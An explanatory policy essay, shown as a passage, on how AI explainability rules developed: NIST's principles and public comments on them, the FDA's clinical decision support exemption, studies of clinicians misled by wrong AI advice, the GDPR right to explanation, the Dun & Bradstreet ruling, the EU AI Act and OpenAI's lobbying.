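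Explanations written for groups work for most purposes, since a lender cannot interview every applicant before writing to her. Regulation B's standard reasons likewise rest on a guess about what applicants in general will understand. The problem is who defines the group. A bank that tested its letters on "customers" might find that most people understood them and miss that those with little experience of credit did not.

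### How accurate an explanation must be

The Bank Policy Institute asked NIST for stricter wording on one point, the draft's statement that the explanation principle "does not require that the evidence be correct, informative, or intelligible". The institute understood that other principles covered these qualities, but it thought readers might conclude that incorrect explanations were acceptable.

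The institute was less demanding about the accuracy principle itself. It argued that without a common way to measure accuracy, a bank could not know when it had done enough. It also doubted that 100% accuracy was a worthwhile goal. NIST's draft had reviewed evidence that people often misreport why they made a decision, and the institute suggested that a standard equal to or higher than the human one might suit machines better. It added that people might be comfortable with less accuracy in some uses.

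These two positions are compatible in theory, because an explanation can be simplified without being false. But an outsider cannot tell a simplification from an error without a way to measure accuracy.

Burt and Hall also started from the missing measure, but they asked NIST to supply one. They described three checks from their own work.

- A tester can simulate data in which the true causes are known. If the tester invents applicants whose scores depend only on debt, an explanation tool should name debt.
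- A lender that is replacing a simpler model can compare the new explanations with the old ones.
- A tester can make a small change to the data or the model and see whether the explanations stay the same.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, objected to the argument from human fallibility in its *Comment Template for First Public Draft of Four Principles* (2020). It feared that readers would take human performance as an acceptable threshold for machines, and asked NIST to state that human performance was not such a threshold.

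The Future of Life Institute had the better argument. A loan officer's account of her own thinking is very hard to verify, but anyone with access to a model can lower the debt listed in an application, run the model again and see whether the score changes. The unreliability of human explanations is therefore a poor excuse for a bank not to check the reasons given for its model's scores.

The Center for Data Innovation doubted that the accuracy of explanations mattered much for trust. It cited a 2019 experiment in which 327 people used systems of varying accuracy that detected offensive tweets. People generally trusted the more accurate systems more. Any explanation, right or wrong, reduced trust in a highly accurate system, and no explanation increased trust in an inaccurate one. The Center concluded that performance can matter more than explanation, which is reasonable if the aim is adoption.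 But a refused applicant may need an explanation that makes her doubt the decision.

### What NIST changed

The final text appeared in September 2021. The table compares the wording of each principle with the requests in these five letters.

| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 | Related requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons for "all" outputs | Evidence or reasons for "outputs and/or processes", and only for systems that are meant or required to be explainable | Bank Policy Institute and ITI: not every system. ITI and Future of Life Institute: cover training data as well |
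| Meaningful | Understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to "the intended consumer(s)" | Bank Policy Institute: judge by group. Center for Data Innovation: choose between group and individual. ITI: use one term for the recipient |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflects the system's process for generating the output | Correctly reflects the reason for the output "and/or" accurately reflects the system's process | Bank Policy Institute: doubt about full accuracy. Burt and Hall: ways to measure it. Neither proposed the new wording |
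| Knowledge limits | Works only as designed and with sufficient confidence | Keeps both conditions | Center for Data Innovation and ITI wanted changes, which NIST did not make |

NIST thanked commenters but published no replies to individual points, so most of the evidence of their influence is in the wording of the final text. The clearest influence came from an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, and two practitioners, Burt and Hall. The institute asked NIST to count an agent's actions as outputs, using a self-driving car as the example. The final text defines an output as an outcome or an action, and mentions automated driving. It also includes the institute's point that some systems can give several counterfactuals, meaning examples of what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Burt and Hall complained that the draft overlooked a paper on self-explaining neural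 networks, and the final text cites it. They also objected to the label "self-explainable" for models that people can read directly and proposed "interpretable" instead. NIST settled on "self-interpretable".

Fewer changes matched the industry's requests, but these matter more. Phillips and colleagues now acknowledge that "not all AI systems may require explanations", as the Bank Policy Institute and ITI had urged, and no longer use the word "obligates". The two associations probably influenced the revision, although other letters may have made the same obvious point. NIST gave no test for deciding which systems need an explanation, so the associations won the exemption without the risk scale that was supposed to justify it.

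The words "and/or processes" have several possible sources. The Bank Policy Institute had complained that the draft dealt only with outputs and ignored the governance around them. The Future of Life Institute wanted information about training data, because a system that misidentifies cardinals in winter may have been trained only on summer photographs of them, and a reason attached to a single output would not reveal this. ITI also asked NIST to cover data. Phillips and colleagues cite British guidance in defining "process", which they take to include documentation and information about the data used in development. The addition of processes is therefore weak evidence that the banks persuaded NIST.

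The Future of Life Institute wanted information about the process in addition to reasons for outputs. Because the final wording uses "or", a system can meet the explanation principle with documents about its process alone, without giving a reason for any particular decision. Banks already hold such documents because of SR 11-7. An examiner can use them to look for, say, a variable that stands in for race, but they don't tell a customer why the bank closed her account. The change did not affect loan refusals, for which Regulation B still required specific reasons.

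"The intended consumer(s)" has a similar effect. It ends the confusion that the Center for Data Innovation noticed, and the longer discussion in the final text still mentions differences between individuals. But it lets whoever designs the explanation decide whom it is for. If a bank names its own validators as the audience, the explanation can be fully meaningful even if no customer understands it. The abstract of the final report still refers to explanations that "individual users" can understand, so the report can be read either way.

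NIST accepted the bank association's complaint about its wording on accuracy and revised the explanation principle, but the meaning stayed the same. The principle is now "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". NIST also wrote that its accuracy principle allows flexibility in metrics, and that a simple account is enough for some audiences. Its example is a professor who describes a finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate.

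A new section reviews ways to evaluate explanations. In one type of test, researchers remove the features identified as important and measure how much the output changes. In lending, a tester would replace an applicant's high card balances with typical ones. If the score hardly moved, a letter attributing her score to her balances would be wrong. Burt and Hall had wanted roughly this, but NIST described the tests without recommending one or setting a passing mark, so lenders still could not tell which method a regulator would accept.

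Another new section covers risk management and cites SR 11-7, which both the Bank Policy Institute and Burt and Hall had mentioned. It mostly concerns risks that explanations create, such as a user collecting enough of them to uncover trade secrets. Burt and Hall had similarly argued that outsiders can use explanations to steal models or extract private training data. The section does not include the rule the banks had asked for, that riskier systems should provide fuller explanations.

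NIST turned down several other industry requests. It kept the name "principles" and did not rule out using them in testing or certification. It also kept a footnote that cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a law requiring information about the reasoning behind decisions. The Center for Data Innovation had asked NIST to delete the footnote, arguing that the Act does not require credit bureaus to share the rationale behind their decisions. The objection was weak, because since 2003 the Act has entitled consumers to the key factors behind their credit scores. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute asked for a warning about human performance and did not get it. The final text reports the disagreement over whether machines should do better than people and takes no position.

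### The financial agencies ask for views

In March 2021, while NIST was revising its draft, the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the CFPB and the National Credit Union Administration jointly asked how financial institutions used AI. They also wanted to know whether clarifications from the agencies would help institutions use AI safely and comply with the law, including consumer protection law. They extended the deadline for responses by a month, to 1 July. The FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the responses.

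The FDIC lists 49 letters. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute wrote one with four other trade groups, and then each wrote its own. Lenders such as Upstart, Oportun and Cross River Bank responded, as did TransUnion and the software company SAS. The German financial regulator BaFin also sent a letter, as did two members of Congress, Maxine Waters and Bill Foster.

Consumer and civil society groups took a much larger part than they had at NIST. The National Consumer Law Center, the Center for Responsible Lending and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition wrote to the financial agencies, and none of them appears on NIST's list. Two more letters came from coalitions of 44 and 23 organisations. Borrowers' advocates probably follow the agencies that write and enforce lending rules more closely than they follow a measurement institute. NIST therefore chose between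 "individual users" and "intended consumers" largely without them, although the choice concerned the people they represent.

The FDIC also disclosed eight staff meetings on the request, with companies such as Upstart and the fairness-testing firm FairPlay AI, two banks, and the Bank Policy Institute, but none with a consumer group. Other agencies may have held their own meetings. The five agencies had issued no joint rule or guidance on explainability by the end of 2021, so there is no revised text that could show whether the meetings had any influence.

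Banks therefore continued to apply the 2011 documentation standard to machine-learning models. Each bank's reviewers still chose the explanation method and judged whether it was accurate enough, subject to any questions from examiners.

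## Clinical software and the doctor's ability to check it, 2016 to 2026

In the United States, a maker of clinical software can help keep its product outside medical device regulation by making the product's advice easy to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and often requires a maker to submit evidence before selling one. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. One kind is clinical decision support, which helps clinicians choose diagnoses, tests or treatments. It is excluded only if, among other conditions, it enables the clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.

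The less that phrase requires, the more products can reach hospitals without FDA review, leaving the clinician who receives the advice as the main outside check on them.

### The exemption's conditions

Software has to meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains one by one.

- *Inputs*: the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern from a system such as a heart monitor. It may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is not.
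- *Medical information*: the software displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
- *Recommendations*: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software that advises patients or their families remains a device.
- *Review*: its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to "rely primarily" on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

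Software that meets all four conditions is still not exempt if it meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of devices. The government can also regulate an exempt product if it finds that the product would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but it must first publish the proposal and take comments.

The review condition concerns what the maker intends. Congress did not require evidence that doctors check the advice or catch mistakes when they do.

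### How the clause reached the Act

Several bills preceded the Act, and industry groups did not all support the same one. The first, the SOFTWARE Act of October 2013, had 38 cosponsors from both parties, according to ProPublica's *SOFTWARE Act of 2013*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Proposed SOFTWARE Act Amends Software Regulations* reported that a later version would have kept software under regulation if it recommended a single treatment. The 2014 PROTECT Act would have limited the FDA's authority over some clinical software. IBM, Verizon, and the health technology companies athenahealth and McKesson supported it, according to *Fischer, King React to Administration's Draft Health IT Report*, from Senator Deb Fischer's office. But HealthExec reported that the mHealth Regulatory Coalition, an alliance of healthcare providers and makers of devices and software, opposed it.

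The clause that became law came from a third bill, the MEDTECH Act, which Senators Michael Bennet and Orrin Hatch drafted in late 2014. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, welcomed the bill in Health Data Management's *Bill Seeks to Deregulate Decision Support Software, Patient Records*. He said the coalition had argued for the same approach for several years. By his account, the FDA would not regulate software if users could "see through the software to the original data and clinical intelligence" and decide for themselves.

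This is fairly good evidence of influence, because the coalition had a position before the bill existed and the bill adopted it. But the evidence comes from the coalition's own lawyer, who had an interest in taking credit. His definition is also demanding. A program that retrieves a guideline and matches it to a patient's records can easily meet the definition, but a model that has learned its own patterns from thousands of records may have no "clinical intelligence" for a doctor to see.

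The Senate health committee then made one condition of the exemption stricter and another looser. The U.S. Senate's *MEDTECH Act* (2016) prints the bill as introduced in April 2015 beside the version the committee approved a year later. The 2015 text exempted software if the maker did not intend clinicians to rely "solely" on its recommendations. The committee changed this to "primarily", which is stricter because a doctor who glances at the chart before accepting a suggestion is not relying solely on the software. The 2015 text also required that the software actually enable review, but the committee required only that the maker intend it to.

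Policy & Medicine's *New Bill Would Exempt Low-Risk Medical Software and Apps from FDA Regulation* (2014) reproduces an early version of the bill that kept the FDA's authority over software it already regulated as medium or high risk. The 2015 text lacked this protection, and the committee restored part of it by adding the exception for the highest-risk class and the procedure for dangerous products. Congress enacted the committee's wording of the review clause.

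IBM's Watson system answered doctors' questions by searching medical literature and patient data. *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015), a Bloomberg story in the Star Tribune, described IBM's two-year lobbying campaign to keep Watson free of most FDA oversight. An early House draft of the Cures Act would have exempted Watson, according to Janet Marchibroda, a former IBM employee who worked at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The geneticist Eric Topol, who used Watson, thought it needed less regulation than traditional devices because doctors make the final diagnosis. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist, wanted it to go through the same clinical trials as any device.

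IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, according to a Stat report summarised by Fierce Healthcare. That figure covers all of IBM's lobbying, and the company said only a fraction concerned health software. Fierce Healthcare also noted that the Act did not give IBM the complete immunity it had hoped for, because Watson was exempt only if doctors could review the basis of its advice. The industry as a whole still did well, and Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* described its lobbyists as "delighted" just before the House vote in November 2016.

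### What the FDA wanted clinicians to see

The Act does not say how much of the basis for a recommendation a clinician must see. The FDA has addressed this in guidance that indicates which products it will pursue.

The FDA's first draft guidance, in December 2017, set the demanding test that users should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software, and that its sources should be public. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb applied the idea to patients as well as professionals, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues guidance on its digital health regulatory policies* (2017). The law firm Akin Gump's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Exemptions for Digital Health Software* found that the draft did not draw a precise line between exempt and regulated software, and attributed this partly to the 21st Century Cures Act. A doctor can't work through a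 neural network's calculations as she could follow a published guideline to a drug recommendation. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, asked whether such software could give explanations a doctor would understand.

The second draft, in September 2019, asked makers to describe in plain language the software's purpose, its users, its inputs, the data behind its algorithm and the logic of its recommendations. The FDA also proposed not to enforce its rules against some lower-risk software even if clinicians could not review the basis for its advice. It dropped this proposal in the final version, as National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Technology* noted.

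That final version appeared in September 2022, and the consultancy Innolitics transcribed it in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022). To satisfy the review condition, the FDA recommended that a maker tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients;
- which patient data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be;
- how the algorithm works, what data its developers used and how it performed in clinical studies, including for groups of patients in which it was less reliable or untested;
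- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted data.

One of the FDA's examples shows how much this required. A hypothetical program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its label reports that developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The FDA would still regulate it because the maker has not told the clinician which facts from the record the program uses, which ones most influenced the recommendation, or whether the developers tested it on separate data.

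The FDA also read the recommendations condition strictly. A program failed if it gave one specific answer instead of a list, calculated a patient's risk of a disease, or supported a decision that had to be made quickly. The agency was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It argued that a single answer makes this worse, and that a hurried clinician has too little time to consider anything else. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the final text significantly narrowed the exemption compared with the 2019 draft.

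### The petitions and the 2026 revision

According to MedTech Dive, the sepsis-detection software company Bayesian Health and the Mayo Clinic found the stricter text's clarity helpful. A firm that expects to go through FDA review anyway has little to lose from rules that make its competitors do the same.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw its guidance on clinical decision support software, arguing that it exceeded the agency's legal authority and would discourage innovation, according to Al-Faruque (2023), *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*. The coalition included software developers that the FDA had not traditionally regulated and device makers that it had, according to FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance*. It wanted the FDA to accept that exempt software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment,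 and not to treat software as a device just because it supported an urgent decision. The law professor Barbara Evans filed a second petition, raising First Amendment objections, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*.

The coalition had a good legal argument about single recommendations. The Act does not mention a list of options, and Congress had seen a bill with an explicit rule on single treatments before it passed a version without that rule. The coalition's argument about urgency was weaker, because a nurse who has two minutes to act can't review the basis for a recommendation.

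The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. In the post *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two lawyers who follow the agency, compared the January text with the old one. They found it unusual that the FDA had made such changes without inviting public comment.

Software that gives only one recommendation still fails the recommendations condition, but the FDA says it will not enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The same policy covers some risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this has the same effect for developers as a full exemption, except that the FDA can withdraw the policy. The coalition therefore got most of what it wanted on single recommendations. The FDA changed its reasoning on urgency but not the outcome,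 because it moved time pressure from the recommendations condition to the review condition, which urgent software still fails.

The petition's effect on the revision is unclear. The FDA published no responses to comments that might credit it, and almost three years passed between the two. The chairman of the Senate health committee had also criticised the 2022 text for adding conditions without a basis in the Act, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The petition may have given a list of complaints to an administration that already wanted to deregulate.

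Under the new policy, the software's maker will in practice usually decide that only one option is clinically appropriate before any doctor sees the recommendation. The doctor ought to be checking, among other things, whether there was a reasonable alternative. But requiring software to list extra drugs that no competent doctor would prescribe doesn't help the doctor either.

The FDA also relaxed what it asks makers to disclose. In 2022 it wanted a summary of the logic or methods behind the software's recommendations. It now wants a summary of the "general approach", with as much detail as suits the user, which *could* include the logic or methods. In 2022 it also asked for background information on inputs, algorithm, datasets and validation, but the corresponding sentence now mentions only "underlying sources". Gonzalez and Newberger, who had thought the 2022 disclosures nearly impossible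 for some products, welcomed the change on behalf of companies with complex or proprietary algorithms.

At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, officials said their recommendations on independent review had not fundamentally changed. That is partly right, since the guidance keeps the detailed list and the mammogram example, in which a program counts as a device because its maker does not disclose the key variables. But a maker that wants to disclose less can now cite one part of the guidance to argue against another.

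The FDA also advises makers to avoid "information overload" by putting the most relevant information first and offering further detail as appropriate. The Federal Reserve Board's advice about four reasons is similar but does not include offering further detail.

### A sepsis alert and an antibiotic suggestion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that can worsen within hours. Suppose a hospital's software reviews a patient's records, alerts a nurse that the patient may have sepsis, and suggests an antibiotic. The FDA considers software functions separately, so the alert and the suggestion can have different legal statuses.

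| What the software does | 2022 reading | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts staff that a patient may have sepsis | Device | Device |
| Names one antibiotic for a patient who needs it urgently | Device | Device |
| Names one antibiotic when there is time to think | Device | FDA does not enforce its rules if only one option is appropriate |
| Lists several antibiotics when there is time to think | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
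| Estimates long-term risk of heart trouble from routine data | Device | FDA does not enforce its rules if only one output is appropriate |
| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | Device |

The FDA uses a sepsis alert as an example in both its 2022 and 2026 texts. In 2022 the FDA classed the alert as a device because it gave a specific diagnostic output and supported an urgent decision. In 2026 the FDA also cites the review condition. An alert that analysed hourly heart rate and oxygen readings would fail the inputs condition too, because the FDA treats such readings as a pattern. A sepsis alert therefore remains a device even if its maker fully explains how it works.

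The FDA's revision affects software that gives a single answer, such as a program that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. In 2022, giving only one answer would have been enough to make this program a device. Now the maker can sell it without FDA review if the use is not urgent, no other drug is appropriate and the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation.

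Suppose the software recommends a penicillin, but the patient is allergic to it and his allergy is recorded only in a letter from another hospital. A line showing that the allergy field is empty would help the doctor, because she could ask him about allergies, but a summary stating that the software uses machine learning and published guidelines would not. Both versions of the guidance recommend showing missing data, which is probably the most useful disclosure on the list. It also takes little extra work, since the software has already detected which fields are empty.

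### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The exemption rests on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong. In both 2022 and 2026, the FDA's only citation on automation bias was a 2004 aeronautics institute conference paper on time-critical decision systems, although more direct evidence exists.

*How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to the exemption. In it, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants based on descriptions of patients with depression, some of which came with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy overall. When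 the recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians did significantly worse than when they decided alone, which suggests that such explanations can make bad advice more persuasive.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some clinicians saw only a model's predictions, and others also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers deliberately biased the model in some cases, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

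Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without the model. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The 2.3-point improvement from adding heat maps to the biased model was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points).

This is a limited test of the exemption, because software that reads X-rays fails the inputs condition and the FDA regulates it however well its maker explains it. A heat map also shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output. The FDA lists more useful information, such as the guideline behind a recommendation and the facts about the patient that matched it. Doctors might catch more errors with that kind of explanation.

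Both experiments used older kinds of model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six. That group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for physicians who received correct advice. The trial was small and did not compare explained with unexplained advice, but it suggests that training alone does not keep physicians from being misled by wrong advice. In all three experiments, the clinicians worked on written cases and could not question a patient or consult a colleague.

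The FDA says that some makers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice. It matters what those tests measure. In *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. An AI suggestion shifted their doses, but adding a simple explanation of which factors mattered did not shift them further. The doctors' own ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations affected what they prescribed.

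A maker that asks doctors whether they found its explanation helpful could therefore get a good result that means very little. It would learn more by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the doctors reject. The FDA does not ask for such a test in its guidance.

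## The right to an explanation and the EU AI Act, 2016 to 2026

American law requires explanations from particular industries, such as lenders and makers of clinical software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, covers automated decisions about people in almost every industry.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require an organisation that makes automated decisions about a person to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her what the processing means for her. The duty applies at least to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Article 22 adds the right to have a human step in, to state her view and to contest the decision.

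Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention an explanation. A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

A phone company could tell all its customers that it scores them on age, address and payment record. That would be information about the logic of its system, but a customer it refused would still not know which of the three had counted against her.

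### How the explanation ended up in the preamble

The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the General Data Protection Regulation contained no right to an explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed adding one to the article on automated decisions and extending that article to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The Council, which represents national governments, moved the explanation to a recital in its draft of December 2014. The final text followed the Council in putting the explanation in a recital, and the article covers only decisions that are solely automated.

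Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, compared these drafts and concluded that legislators had deliberately made the explanation non-binding. The drafts support this conclusion, because the safeguards in the recital and the article are otherwise almost identical. But they do not show why the Council wanted the change. It helped companies that score customers, but also governments, which make automated decisions about taxes and benefits. Without a document showing that companies lobbied for it, the change is poor evidence of industry influence.

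Wachter and colleagues also distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. The notices under Articles 13 and 14 go out when an organisation collects data, before it has decided anything, so they can only describe the system. A person can use the right of access in Article 15 after a decision, but Wachter and colleagues thought this right also covered only the system, judging by how courts and governments had applied the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Other legal scholars found this reading too narrow, and the question stayed open until 2025.

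### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had found that she was not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company sued, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

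The information it had given her was of little use. It had said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" and had given her a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had been unfavourable.

An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had done enough, even though it had provided nothing further. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires. The Court had already decided in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the firm receiving it relies on it heavily. A scoring company therefore cannot simply send the customer back to the phone operator for an explanation.

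The Court held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It used Recital 71 to reach this conclusion, so the wording that the Council had moved to the preamble influenced what the articles mean.

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it *actually* applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. If the real assessment differed from the one it showed her, it has to explain the difference.
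- The explanation must be concise and in plain language. A complex formula does not satisfy the duty, and neither does a detailed account of every step.
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- For a credit profile, a national court may accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The last point is the most useful to applicants. In the earlier scorecard example, neither of the two lawful American letters told the applicant that her score would still have been too low with a perfect payment record. A statement of what would have changed the result would have to address this.

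This form of explanation shares a weakness with the American rules, though. An applicant with several low factors could reach the cutoff in many ways, and the company chooses which of them to describe. It could report that a longer credit history would have helped and leave out her postcode. The Court suggested that a national judge might find such an explanation sufficient, but it set no rules for choosing the examples.

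### Trade secrets

A company can have a serious argument for withholding its scoring method. EU law protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet all three conditions. If one applicant could obtain it, competitors could too, and some applicants would adjust their data to suit it. The GDPR's recitals state that access to data should not adversely affect trade secrets. Disclosure can also affect other people's privacy. The expert in CK's case wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check it had treated her consistently.

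Most people don't need the formula, and the Court considers a formula too complex to count as an explanation, so a company can't defend its silence by saying that the formula is secret. Under the same recital, trade secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The Vienna judges added that if nobody can check the explanation, a company can give a false one, and they saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was contrary to the facts.

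The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because a country cannot decide in advance a question that must be weighed case by case. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes from the ruling that laws and practices that treat secrecy as an automatic reason to refuse access need revision.

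This answer is sound in principle, but it leaves a lot to the authorities. The Vienna court's expert thought CK needed the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. With these she could have redone the calculation. The Court did not give her the means to do this, so in a dispute over secrets she depends on an official to redo the calculation for her. Dun & Bradstreet lost its argument that it need not disclose anything more, but the ruling lets companies withhold their formulas from most applicants. The Court drew on 2018 guidance in which Europe's data protection regulators wrote that companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm.

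The other problem is the effort needed to enforce the right. More than five years passed between the first judgment in CK's favour and the EU Court of Justice's ruling, and few people would litigate that long over a contract worth €10 a month.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The GDPR right has a large gap, because a lender can argue that its decisions are not solely automated if an employee approves each computer recommendation. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include tools for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Four of its duties concern transparency directly.

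- **Instructions for deployers (Article 13).** A developer must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, risks and human oversight. The 2021 proposal already contained most of this. The 2024 text adds information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable". It also weakened one item, because developers now have to report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".
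- **Labelling (Article 50).** The proposal would have required firms to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes. The final text also obliges developers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest.
- **Documentation for general-purpose models (Article 53).** The proposal had no such duty. Developers of models that can do many different tasks must now keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content.
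- **Explanation to affected people (Article 86).** This was also missing in 2021. A person whom a decision seriously affects can now ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, and it applies even if a human made the final decision. A rejected loan applicant could therefore use it to seek an explanation from a bank whose loan officer approved the model's recommendation. The article does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

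Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act defined transparency more strictly. It meant that developers used all available technical means to make the output interpretable, and that deployers understood the system well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected. The final negotiations removed this definition. Parliament's right to an explanation had also covered the input data behind a decision, but the final Article 86 leaves the data out. A borrower needs to see her data to find out that the bank counted someone else's debt as hers. She can still request it under the GDPR if she knows she has that right.

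As a result, the developer of a scoring tool has to give a bank information for explaining the tool's output only where this is "applicable", even though the bank has to explain the main elements of its decisions. If the developer's manual is vague, the bank's explanatory letter will probably be vague too. The published drafts show these changes but not who asked for them.

### What OpenAI asked for

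The evidence about general-purpose models is better. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published documents that *Time* magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. They show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and that the company sent a seven-page paper to the Commission and the Council that September.

OpenAI was mainly concerned that legislators might classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default, which would have brought duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although others could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have treated a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. OpenAI thought it was enough to rely on the Act's requirements to label AI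 content and tell users that they are dealing with a machine.

So OpenAI offered labels showing that a machine wrote a text, in place of the transparency the high-risk duties would have required about how the system performs and where it fails. Labelling was also convenient for the company, which said in the same paper that it already informed users that they were interacting with an AI and was developing tools to detect AI-made images.

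In the paper, OpenAI also asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for people to check. Legislators later added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought this very much met the company's wishes. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of similar groups, about the amendment on authentic-looking content.

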